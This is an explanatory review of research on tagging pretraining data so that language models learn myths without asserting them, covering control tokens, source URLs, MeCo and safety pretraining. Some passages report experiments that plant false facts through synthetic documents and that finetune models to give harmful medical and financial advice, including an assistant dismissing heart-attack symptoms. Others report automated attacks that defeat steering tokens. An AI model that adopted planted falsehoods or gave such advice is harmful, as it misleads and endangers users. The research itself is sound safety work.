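# Tagging false claims in pretraining data: can a language model know a myth without asserting it?

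## The problem and the proposal

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any document. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

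The pretraining objective does not take truth into account. It trains a model to give a false sentence that people write often a higher probability than a true one that they write rarely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, the statistical problem of fitting a probability distribution to samples. On that account, the ideal base model would match the distribution of its training text exactly, including any myths in the text.

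### Imitative falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call the resulting errors imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They contrast these with errors that come from failing to learn a task. When asked for 1241 times 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643. It had failed to learn multiplication, which more or better training should fix. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered with the imitative falsehood that you may develop arthritis. It had learned its training text rather well, so further training on the same text should make this answer more likely.

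TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out such answers, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. This standard was lenient because it counted "No comment" as truthful. The model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person. Within a model family, larger models generally did worse. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

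Lin and colleagues had thrown out many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so they checked whether the low scores might reflect odd phrasing that trips up that model. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions left scores about the same. The GPT-Neo/J models, which had played no part in the selection, also got less truthful with size. Lin and colleagues could not exclude some subtler weakness in how models handle the content of these questions, but imitation is the most natural reading of the results.

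The strongest models have since largely caught up with humans on the old myths. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably close to human level on a two-choice version and found that larger models no longer did worse. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so much of the improvement seems to come from post-training. The two-choice scores may also overstate the models' truthfulness, because in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) a simple classifier using only surface features of the answers, such as the number of negations, picked out the true ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

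Chatbots do, however, repeat recent false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news in January 2026 and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Pretraining text is only part of the cause. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), which covered an earlier NewsGuard audit, misinformation spread partly because developers had given chatbots access to the web and let them answer prompts that they used to decline.

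Imitative falsehoods are also only some of the errors that language models make. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on an error-free corpus would still produce errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to invent birthdays in at least 20% of cases. Tagging would not help with these errors, because it is a remedy for false claims that appear often in the training text.

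### Knowing a myth, believing it and asserting it

A model can know that people say breaking a mirror brings bad luck, which lets it explain where the idea comes from or recognise it in a user's message. It can also treat the claim as true and use it to answer questions that never mention the superstition, such as whether a clumsy glazier should expect bad luck. Here, a model internalises a training text if it treats the text's content as true in this way when answering later questions. The model can also assert the claim by giving it as the answer in its own voice.

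The goal of the tagging proposal is to keep the knowledge without the other two. The ideal model would answer that smashing a mirror only leaves broken glass, though according to an old superstition it brings seven years of bad luck. The smallest GPT-3 also avoided the falsehood, but its answer would be useless to anyone who wanted to know about the superstition.

In practice, whether a model asserts a claim can differ from whether it treats the claim as true. The best evidence comes from experiments that deliberately plant false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted claims such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They then measured "belief depth", which covers whether the model uses the claim in loosely related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim under challenge, and whether its internal activations for the claim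 resemble those for true statements. Putting the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot gets before a conversation, made a model apply it when writing code or making rough estimates. But the model often gave the claim up when a second model argued against it, so it seems to have asserted the claim with little belief in it.

Synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many machine-written documents that all present one claim as true, had a deeper effect. Models trained this way mostly defended the claim, and some tried to persuade their opponent. But they were not always consistent. One model, taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

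So a single question is a poor test of what a model has internalised, and examining its activations does not fully settle the matter either. A standard probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, mostly classed planted claims as true even when they came from the prompt alone, although models often abandoned those claims in debate. Other internal measures track behaviour better. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a readout of falsity averaged 0.534 for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one in an ordinary model, and that model held to a false fact from its prompt in 0.6% of conversations with push-back. After training that taught models to treat tagged facts as true, the readout fell nearly to zero and they held to the false fact in 47 to 55% of conversations. A tag can evidently raise both belief and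 assertion, but the proposal needs a tag that keeps both low.

### The arithmetic of mixed sources

Why a tag might do that is easiest to see in a formula. Let x be a passage and c its source, or anything else that a tag could record about it. In a corpus of mixed origin,

$$p(x) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

where p(c) is the share of the corpus that comes from source c, and p(x | c) is the probability that this source writes x. Ordinary pretraining fits the left-hand side. Its loss is the average of −log q(x), with q(x) the probability that the model gives to the passage, and this average is lowest when q equals p. Conditional pretraining places the tag in front of the passage and has the model predict the passage given the tag. The loss becomes the average of −log q(x | c), which is lowest when q(x | c) equals p(x | c) for each tag separately. The text is the same in both cases, but with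 tags the model no longer has to blend the sources into one voice.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of two sources that a model might blend. The CDC, the American public health agency, writes that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, while the conspiracy site InfoWars writes that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Suppose that a corpus holds 100 passages on some myth. Sixty come from sites that repeat myths, and 90% of those passages assert it. Forty come from reference sites, and 5% of those assert it. That makes 56 assertions, 54 from the first group and 2 from the second. An idealised model that matches frequencies exactly will therefore assert the myth 56% of the time if it trained without tags. If it trained with tags and the prompt carries the reference tag, it will assert the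 myth 5% of the time.

The difference can be larger in use. Lin and colleagues had their models always output the most probable next token. Under that rule, if asserting and not asserting the myth were the only two continuations, the untagged model would assert it every time, because asserting it has a 56% probability, and the model with the reference tag would never assert it.

The 5% is a kind of floor, because a model that perfectly imitates reference sites also imitates their mistakes, and no real source is right about everything. The formula gives only how often the ideal model asserts the myth under each tag, not whether the model has internalised the myth. A low rate of assertion is therefore not yet evidence that the tag has prevented the model from internalising it.

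The 56% figure holds only when the model has no other evidence about the source. Any text before the claim provides such evidence, and the ideal untagged model uses it to update its weights p(c). Suppose the opening lines of a passage are nine times as likely on a reference site as on a myth-repeating one, and otherwise have no bearing on whether the passage asserts the myth. The odds that the passage comes from a reference site then rise from 40:60 to 360:60, or six to one. The rate of assertion drops to about 17%, so style alone has a good part of the effect that a tag would have.

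The proposal has a problem that follows from the same calculation. People type their questions without tags, but conditional pretraining fits a distribution only for each tag and none for untagged prompts. A model that falls back on the average over its tags returns to 56%. A developer can invisibly add the reference tag to every prompt, or finish with a cooldown, a last stage of pretraining on untagged text, so that the model works without tags. The result of a cooldown depends heavily on which text it includes.

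### Kinds of tag, and four views of them

The simplest tag is a control token, a symbol that developers add to the model's vocabulary, such as one for good text and one for bad. The symbol has no meaning at first. The model learns its meaning only from the passages that follow it, and a person or classifier has to choose those passages. If they could judge every passage correctly, all 56 assertions in the example would carry the bad symbol and the ideal rate under the good symbol would be zero, which is better than any tag for whole sites could do. But they would need to know whether each claim is true.

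Source metadata, usually a page's web address or domain, can be added without judging whether the page's claims are true, because whoever collected the page already has its address. But the address doesn't indicate whether they are, so the model has to learn which domains are reliable.

A prose note on reliability gives the verdict in ordinary words, such as "The article below repeats a claim that medical trials contradict." The note can be as specific as its writer likes, and a model that can already process English does not have to learn a new code. Some web text already comes with such notes, such as the verdicts on fact-checking sites, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that these verdicts might be one way models learn to group true and false statements.

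People who favour tagging mostly accept the arithmetic. They want to keep the text that repeats myths, because a model learns from it what people believe, and the tag lets the model associate a claim with the people who make it. When the model is used, the developer asks it to write as a reliable source would.

Others doubt that models need tags, because text already reveals so much about its source. Building on this idea, Joshi and colleagues propose the persona hypothesis, in which models group sources that share features and write as one group or another. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), models trained on conflicting claims preferred the versions written in the style of newspapers and scientific reports, perhaps because text in those styles tends to agree with the rest of the data.

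A more pessimistic view is that a model internalises the claims it trains on, largely regardless of the surrounding text. Slocum and colleagues put a marker at the start of every synthetic document, partly to stop the planted claim from surfacing in unrelated conversations, but their models still used the claim in tasks that looked nothing like the documents. The marker did not indicate that the documents were false, so this was hardly a fair test of a reliability tag. It does show that a label in front of a text is not enough by itself to stop a model from using the text's claims elsewhere.

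The last camp prefers to change the text. Deleting the 60 passages from myth-repeating sites leaves 2 assertions in 40, the same 5% rate as the reference tag, without needing a tag in the prompt. But deletion also removes most of what the model would have learned about the myth and the people who repeat it. Rewriting tries to preserve that knowledge by turning a passage that asserts the myth into one that reports who asserts it and why they are wrong.

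## The case for control tokens that mark text as good or bad

With control tokens, a developer could train a model on all 100 passages from the example, so that it learns what myth-repeating text looks like. The developer could then ask it only for the kind of text that follows the good token.

Supporters think marking text with control tokens works better than training a model to imitate everything and correcting it afterwards, because large models rarely forget what they trained on. They also expect the model to learn useful things from the bad text. A post that makes false claims about vaccines still contains grammar, geography and everyday reasoning, and a model trained on many such posts should be better at recognising others like them.

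### Control codes in CTRL

In *CTRL*, an early case of conditional pretraining, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) brought control codes to large language models. At Salesforce, they trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. Every sequence started with a code for the collection it came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums.

The codes strongly affected what the model wrote. Given the opening words "A knife", it wrote a scary story under the horror code and a satisfied customer's review under the review code. Keskar and colleagues could also add a star rating after the review code. With five stars the model praised a hair product, and with one star it complained about a flimsy phone case. The rating is the closest precedent for a token that marks text as good or bad, although it controlled whether the reviewer liked the product, not the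 quality of the review.

### Conditional pretraining step by step

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used codes that rate the text instead of naming its origin. They split each document into segments, using sentences for prose and lines for computer code. A scoring function R gives each segment x a number, which is higher for better text. Each segment is then preceded by the good token if R(x) is at least a threshold t, and by the bad token otherwise.

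Suppose a forum post reads "Thanks for the recipe. Only an idiot would use margarine. Butter works better." The first and third sentences would get the good token, and the second would get the bad one. Earlier work mostly used one token for a whole document, but Korbak and colleagues found that tagging segments worked substantially better.

They tried this on three kinds of bad text, each with its own automatic scorer:

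- For toxicity, they used Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. R was minus the probability that the sentence is toxic.
- For personal information, they used a tool that finds email addresses, phone numbers, names and the like. R was minus the number of items per character.
- For Python code, they used a program that checks lines against PEP8, the language's style guide. R was minus the number of violations per character.

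The threshold for personal information and code was zero, so a segment got the bad token if it contained a single detected item of personal information or a single code violation. The listed threshold for toxicity was 0.00056. This seems to be a probability of toxicity. If so, many inoffensive sentences also got the bad token.

The model then trains on the text and the tokens together. For a document with n segments, with c for the tokens and q for the model's probabilities, training maximises

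$$\log q(c_1, x_1, \dots, c_n, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log q(c_i \mid c_{<i}, x_{<i}) + \log q(x_i \mid c_{\le i}, x_{<i}) \right]$$

The first term in the brackets trains the model to predict the tag, that is, to guess from the preceding text whether the next segment will be good or bad. The second term is conditional pretraining, applied to one segment at a time.

Because of this first term, a model that the developer starts off with the good token may produce a bad token a few sentences later and continue with bad text. Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of the bad token to zero. In the toxicity and personal information tasks they also blocked further good tokens, so the one at the start had to steer the whole sample. They left 1% of sentences untagged in training, which slightly improved how the model handled ordinary text.

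### What the tokens changed

Korbak and colleagues used the architecture of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has 124 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many as CTRL. They trained each model on 3.32 billion tokens from either 1.95 million documents of general text or 1.5 million Python files.

They compared conditional pretraining with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering, the closest rival, drops documents that score badly. Unlikelihood training keeps the bad segments but trains the model to give their tokens a low probability. The other two methods come from reinforcement learning and give more weight to segments with higher scores.

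*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* measured bad text by scoring 4,096 unprompted samples from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with control tokens, about 13 times lower. The paper measured general ability by how far each model's probabilities were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional pretraining, the method that uses control tokens, was the only one that no other method beat on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but did little for the other two tasks. The weighting methods reduced bad text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable.

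Training with the tokens did little harm to the model's ability in English. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, and after finetuning it did about as well on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks. It did clearly worse on programming problems, so tagging by style seems to have hurt its programming ability somewhat.

The tokens also worked less well when introduced late. Korbak and colleagues trained models the ordinary way on half or nine-tenths of the data, then used the tokens for the remainder. On all three tasks, these models produced more bad text than the one trained with tokens from the beginning. On personal information, they scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, compared with 0.0013 for the model with tokens throughout. This supports the claim that preventing a bad habit is easier than training it away, though even the models given tokens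 late got far more correction than developers usually give.

In a harder test, another language model wrote prompts meant to bring out the bad text, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. On toxicity and leaks of personal information, the model with control tokens stayed up to ten times better than the ordinary one, but its scores worsened from round to round. Replies to the worst insults the search found had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the model with control tokens.

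On personal information, however, the tagged model did worse than the ordinary model in the worst case. Its worst prompt was a list of email addresses, which produced replies with 0.058 detected items per character, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model's worst prompt. After five email addresses, a sixth is very likely, whichever control token came first. A prompt containing several paragraphs that assert a myth could weaken the good token's effect in the same way.

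Korbak and colleagues used the same scorer to tag the training text and to grade the samples, so their numbers measure only how well a model avoids whatever the scorer flags. This matters little for code style, where the checker applies the written rules, but a toxicity classifier only roughly approximates human judgement. The model kept its general abilities, but they did not test whether it still knew much about the text it had learned to avoid, for example by asking it to recognise or explain an insult.

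### Tags in larger models

Google used control tokens against toxicity in PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results by tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus, Google identified toxic text with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, but did not disclose the unit of text it scored, the threshold, or enough about the tokens for others to repeat the work. PaLM 2 is weak evidence about how well the method works, but it does show that a major developer thought the method worth using in a commercial model.

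In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues used one tag for potentially unsafe content and no tag for good text. Two classifiers scored each piece of web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher score because they preferred false alarms to misses. They inserted the tag at random positions in unsafe segments, making up 5% of the sequence, which worked better than 3% or 10%.

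Because the tag appears in the middle of unsafe text, the model learns to predict it there, and the developer can use these predictions as a built-in detector. In Safe Beam Search, the model keeps several candidate continuations at each step and computes the probability that the tag comes next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most likely of the rest. This steers the model without putting the tag in the prompt.

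Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. After the usual safety training, nearly all the models refused nearly every request. The researchers then briefly finetuned the models on harmless school maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. After that, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The rate was 20.0% for the model whose pretraining data included rewritten web text, refusals and moral lessons, and about 8% for the model whose data also had tags.

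They also pretrained a model in the ordinary way and used the tag only in finetuning, which gave a rate of about 30%. They conclude from the gap between 8% and 30% that tags need to be there from pretraining onwards. But the second model apparently had none of the rewritten text or moral lessons either, so it's fairer to compare each model with its own counterpart without tags. Early tagging still does better on that comparison, but by a smaller margin. Tags in pretraining cut the rate by about 60% (from 20.0%), and tags in finetuning cut it by a little under a quarter (from 38.8%).

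### Newer designs

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, put the tag after the text. They split documents into segments of around 100 words and used a small safety classifier to tag the end of each segment as safe or unsafe. A model trained on these documents has to predict each tag from the text before it. When it generates text, it tags its own output every few sentences and stops if the tag is unsafe.

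Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, resisted manipulated prompts better than either an ordinary model or the one Maini and colleagues had released. It also classified text as safe or unsafe better than models whose only safety training came after pretraining. These results provide evidence, missing from the earlier experiments, that tagging can improve a model's ability to recognise bad text while making the model less likely to write it.

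Li and colleagues also built a toy world of drugs and their effects, where they could control everything a model learned. They trained two small models on the same text, with all instructions for causing harm removed, and added verdicts for only one of them. They then gave each model the start of an answer to a harmful request. In 30.6% of cases, the model without verdicts continued by naming a drug that would do the harm, compared with 7.6% for the model with verdicts. The model without verdicts had inferred the harmful answers from harmless facts about side effects. A model could probably assemble a myth from true statements in the same way, and tagging the training text would not catch that unless the model had learned to judge its own output.

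A model can also learn what a token means from a description. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) further trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on synthetic documents about a "quarantine" token. The documents explained that AI systems may misbehave for research purposes where the token is present, but behave well elsewhere. The researchers then finetuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in every system prompt, and tested it without the token.

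One version of this model had a misalignment rate of 0.21 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 0.49 for a model that got the same system prompts but never trained on the documents, so the description had some effect beyond that of the label alone. But the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts that resembled the finetuning prompts also brought back the bad behaviour without the token. The whole procedure did no better than simply finetuning with a system prompt that contains a plain English instruction to give harmful advice.

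The tag separates good text from bad imperfectly, much as the email addresses did, because the model also conditions on the rest of the text. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the tags out of the text. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives them through a separate input that the running text cannot overwrite. Instead of two tokens, it uses 844 features of meaning extracted from the internal activations of another language model.

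To test this, they had an automated attacker append text to the prompt to try to cancel a chosen feature. Their model kept 92% of the feature's original strength, while two models of about the same size that got their instructions in the prompt kept 26% and 19%. The separate input therefore seems to fix much of the problem. But Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for one pass through fresh data would take about half as much computing as the pretraining. Korbak and colleagues had expected the labelling to take little computing, because a scorer can be much smaller than the model it helps to train.

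### From toxicity to myths

All of these methods need a score for every stretch of text. Toxicity and code style are unusually easy to score because an insult is visible in the sentence and a style checker needs only the file. Recognizing a false claim often requires knowledge from outside the text. "Bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F" differs from the true sentence only in the number, which should be 350°F, so deciding which sentence gets the bad token requires some knowledge of baking.

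CTRL is an early example. Keskar and colleagues could run the model in reverse to find which control code makes a given sentence most likely. By Bayes' rule, if every source has equal prior weight, that code is also the sentence's most probable source. For "Global warming is a lie." the three likeliest sources included Reddit's conspiracy and science forums. Without the full stop, the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. The science forum also came up for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", because the model had mostly learned where people talk about global warming. Keskar and colleagues warn that the model has no notion of true or false and that competing claims often appear in the same places.

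Even harm is hard to score. One model that Maini and colleagues tried as a scorer gave 4 out of 5 for harm to an article about motorised sunglasses, because of a joke about a glowing ball in the sky that sends out radiation. Another gave a 3 to a sober report on regional climate forecasts. They settled on better scorers, but the problem persists. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited 975 documents that a safety classifier had put in its most severe class. Only 2.7% belonged there, and 61% were harmless, including source code and safety data sheets. A truth scorer that relied on how a text sounds would probably make similar mistakes, marking down true reports that sound alarming.

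Korbak and colleagues put falsehoods first in the list of bad content that motivates their method, but none of their three tasks measures truth. *Safety Pretraining* includes TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, among its tests of general ability, but a model can know a lot of trivia and still repeat myths. Li and colleagues report on attacks and safety classification, and Castillo and colleagues on steering and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues come closest to testing truthfulness, because some of the harmful advice they used depends on false medical claims. In one of their training documents, an AI assistant tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm that a serious heart problem would be obvious. But they graded answers for harmfulness, which is at best an indirect measure of truthfulness.

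Pretraining researchers have begun to treat truth as a separate goal. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) credits the control tokens of 2023 as an early success for safety, but it reports separate models for quality, factuality and safety. These models learn from another language model's ratings of what they write, which is a different technique from tagging.

A developer loses little if the model never writes an insult, but a good answer about the broken mirror has to mention the superstition. A scorer that works sentence by sentence could easily give the bad token to a fact-checker's summary of a claim that the rest of the article refutes. The model would then learn to avoid the subject under the good token instead of discussing it accurately. To prevent this, the scorer would have to distinguish asserting a claim from reporting it, which would often require the surrounding sentences.

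Even if every label were right, falsehood might be harder for a model to learn to recognize than toxicity. Toxic sentences share a vocabulary and a tone, so a model can apply what it learned from some of them to the rest. False claims about mirrors, vaccines and oven temperatures have little in common except that they are false. The easiest thing for a model to learn from the tokens might be whatever style the false passages share, and the good token would then produce text that only sounds reliable. Many of the true answers in TruthfulQA could be identified from surface features, which shows that such shortcuts exist.

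Supporters have a good reply to the question of who would label the text, which is that a chat model could do it. The strongest ones are now nearly as accurate as people on old myths, so a developer could use one to tag passages about mirrors and cracked knuckles on a scale that no group of fact-checkers could match. This would be expensive, because a model that knows enough to do the labelling can't be very small. It would also be least reliable on new claims, where chatbots did badly in NewsGuard's test. Wherever the labelling model is wrong about a claim, it will put the good token on passages that repeat it, and the new model will learn to assert that claim when the developer asks for good text.

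## The case for tagging text with its source

A developer who tags pages with their web addresses doesn't need a labelling model. Most pretraining text comes from crawls, in which a program collects web pages and records their addresses, so adding the tag takes almost no work. In the example of 100 passages, the developer would only need to know of one good reference site and put its address in the prompt, which is much easier than checking every passage.

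Tagging text with its source works only if reliability differs more between sites than within them. The CDC's site is much more reliable than InfoWars, so tags would separate their text usefully. But reddit.com hosts both a science forum and a conspiracy forum, and a single tag for the whole site would not distinguish them.

The model also needs enough pages from a site to learn what the site is like. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, counted the domains in DCLM, an open corpus of filtered web text. The most common 2% of domains have more than about 100 documents each and together supply 65% of the corpus. The rest comes from smaller sites, about which a model can learn little. English Wikipedia, the largest single source, supplies only 0.256% of the documents. Urban Dictionary supplies 0.149%, about twice the share of the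 *New York Times*.

### Grover

Researchers first used source tags in a large model to imitate news sites. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built a model called Grover to find out how convincing machine-written propaganda could be. They treated each news article as five fields and had Grover learn the joint distribution

$$p(\text{domain}, \text{date}, \text{authors}, \text{headline}, \text{body})$$

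so that it could write any field from the others. For each article, they randomly split the fields into two groups and trained Grover to predict the first group, then the second. They also dropped single fields 10% of the time and everything except the body 35% of the time, which taught Grover to write without tags as well.

Grover's training data was 120 GB of articles from the 5,000 domains that Google News indexed. On articles from the month after the training data ended, giving Grover the other four fields lowered its perplexity on the body by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. The largest Grover, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 8.7. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the domain, because the headline also helps predict the article.

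Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", Grover could write the rest of the article. Zellers and colleagues, who describe the domain as an indirect marker of style, give an example of an anti-vaccine article in the style of the *New York Times*. Grover asserted the myth despite the newspaper's domain because it was sampling from p(body | domain, headline), and the headline already contained the false claim. A chatbot with a reliable site's address in its prompt could have the same problem when a user's question assumes a myth is true.

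They also had Grover rewrite articles from known propaganda sites, using the original metadata. Human raters scored the originals 2.19 out of 3 for overall trustworthiness and Grover's versions 2.42. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so these scores mostly reflect style, and Grover's versions were presumably no truer than the originals.

### MeCo

Gao and colleagues applied source tags to general pretraining in a method called MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). For the first 90% of training, every document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text. They keep only the domain of each address, so the article on Bill Gates gets the same tag as every other page of English Wikipedia. The last 10%, the cooldown, uses untagged documents.

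MeCo computes the loss only on the document's tokens, so the model is given the web address but isn't trained to predict it. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, also trained their model to predict its control tokens. When Gao and colleagues trained a model to predict addresses too, benchmark scores fell slightly. But without that training, a MeCo model doesn't learn to predict where a text comes from, so it lacks the kind of built-in detector that Maini and colleagues used.

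In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM and tested them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and common sense. The MeCo model answered 56.7% of questions correctly on average, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text without tags. Without tags, a model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with 33% less data. A model trained on text that a quality classifier had selected scored 56.0%.

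One percentage point is a small difference, and each result comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of the standard model's training on three different sets of text. The averages varied by only about 0.1 points, but this check doesn't measure variation from the first nine-tenths of training.

The gain was also uneven. Summed over the ten benchmarks, it was 10 points, with 5.2 from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 3.3 from TruthfulQA. OpenBookQA scores are noisy, and the standard model's score varied between about 44% and 50% during training. The best evidence that the gain is real is that the average also rose at three other model sizes and on two other corpora, though by only 0.2 points for the smallest model.

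### Why an address might speed up learning

The obvious explanation is that the model learns which sites are worth learning from. An earlier small-scale experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, shows how this could work. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then estimated how many bits of these facts a model stored per parameter.

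One-eighth of the training tokens were useful biographies, in which each person appeared 100 times. The rest were junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that the average person in it appeared less than once. The models learned almost nothing from the junk, but it reduced their capacity for the useful facts by up to a factor of 20, compared with the same number of exposures and no junk. With longer training, at 300 exposures, the reduction shrank to a factor of three.

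Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token in front of every useful biography. With 100 exposures, capacity was now only 2 times lower than without junk. With 300 exposures, the models stored as much as models that had seen each person 100 times in clean data. Nobody told the models what the token meant. It probably helped because it marked in advance which texts contained facts that would come up again.

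They compare the token to adding "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model trained on text with domain names would learn on its own which domains are rich in knowledge. That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which used only two sources, one of which consisted entirely of facts that hardly ever recurred.

Unlike myths, these junk facts were rare, and they contradicted nothing in the useful biographies because they were about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested repetitive junk, filling seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of only 1,000 people. This did not harm the useful facts, even without a token. A popular myth is therefore unlikely to crowd true facts out of a model's memory. However, the model learns both the myth and the correction and may give the wrong one. This experiment could not test that because it had no conflicting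 claims.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the wording of real addresses matters by replacing each domain with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". Pages from the same site still shared a tag, but the tag no longer gave any hint about the site. The average score was again 56.7%. Tags with only the ending of the domain, such as "org", scored lower, at 56.2%. Short topic labels written by another language model did about as well as addresses, at 56.6%, but writing them took about as much computing as the pretraining.

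Gao and colleagues conclude that addresses help mainly by grouping documents. This favours the proposal in one respect, because a model evidently doesn't need to know beforehand that Wikipedia is an encyclopedia. But they leave open how grouping helps. The model might learn to prioritise the useful groups, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, or it might organise its knowledge better without learning which groups are useful. The second would raise benchmark scores just as well but would not make the model less likely to assert myths.

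### Which tags help

A group at EPFL, a Swiss university, compared addresses with other tags. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. They tagged 90% of documents and mixed the untagged 10% in throughout. They tried three tags:

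- the full address of the page
- a quality score, which a classifier gives for educational value
- a label for topic and format, such as health and knowledge article, from 576 combinations

Only the address sped up training. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's final average on nine benchmarks, and by the end it was ahead by 47.8% to 46.7%. Without examples, the gap was only 0.2 points. This is in line with an earlier study of artificial grammars, in which tagging helped only on longer prompts.

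Fan and colleagues also trained a model with MeCo's schedule but could not reproduce its gains. The model scored 46.7%, the same as the standard one. They suggest that differences in data, model and testing software might explain this. Each group therefore found that addresses helped by about one point when it used its own training recipe.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), the same group's next paper, complicates the explanation. It kept the setup but made the tags other than addresses finer. In the first paper, the quality score was in effect 3, 4 or 5, because FineWeb-Edu leaves out pages with lower scores. The new tag gave the score to one more digit, as a number from 25 to 50. It sped up training as much as addresses did, and the model trained with it matched the standard model after 60 billion tokens. Open-ended topic and format labels also helped, though less. The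 coarse versions still had no noticeable effect.

Combining tags gave no lasting benefit. A model given both the address and the fine quality score learned faster at first but ended up about level with the standard model. In the first paper, adding the coarse score to the address had even pushed the average slightly below the standard model's. The address and the quality score may carry overlapping information. When Fan and colleagues trained probes on their models' activations, the probes predicted a document's quality best in models that had seen addresses or fine scores. But quality here is a classifier's rating of how educational a page is, so a clearly written article that repeats a medical myth could score well.

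They also split the address into parts. Models trained with only the domain averaged 47.2%, those with only the rest of the path, such as "/wiki/Metadata", averaged 46.9%, and those with the full address averaged 47.7%. So only part of the benefit comes from knowing the site. The path often summarizes the page, and a model can lower its loss by copying words from it. With the path alone, the loss fell almost as fast as with the full address, but the benchmark scores improved less. A faster drop in loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about its sources.

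The source-based explanation fits least well with the result from five new tokens that were the same for every document and contained no information. Models with these tokens averaged 47.1%, which is about 40% of the gain from full addresses. Attention patterns suggest the model learned to use the tokens differently for high- and low-quality documents, which would mean it detected something about quality from the text alone.

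These results also separate the effect of tags on training speed from their use in steering a model, which matters far more for myths. A control token that divides text into good and bad is about as coarse as a tag can be, so it probably wouldn't speed up training, but Korbak and colleagues steered their models very effectively with one.

### Steering with an address

Gao and colleagues tested whether a web address could make a model's text less toxic. They scored 4,096 samples from each model, using the same kind of classifier as Korbak and colleagues. With en.wikipedia.org in front, the MeCo model's text was several times less toxic than the standard model's unprompted text. This result supports using source tags, because no one had rated any training text for toxicity. The Wikipedia address also made the standard model less toxic, though by less, presumably because the model had learned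 something from the addresses in ordinary web text.

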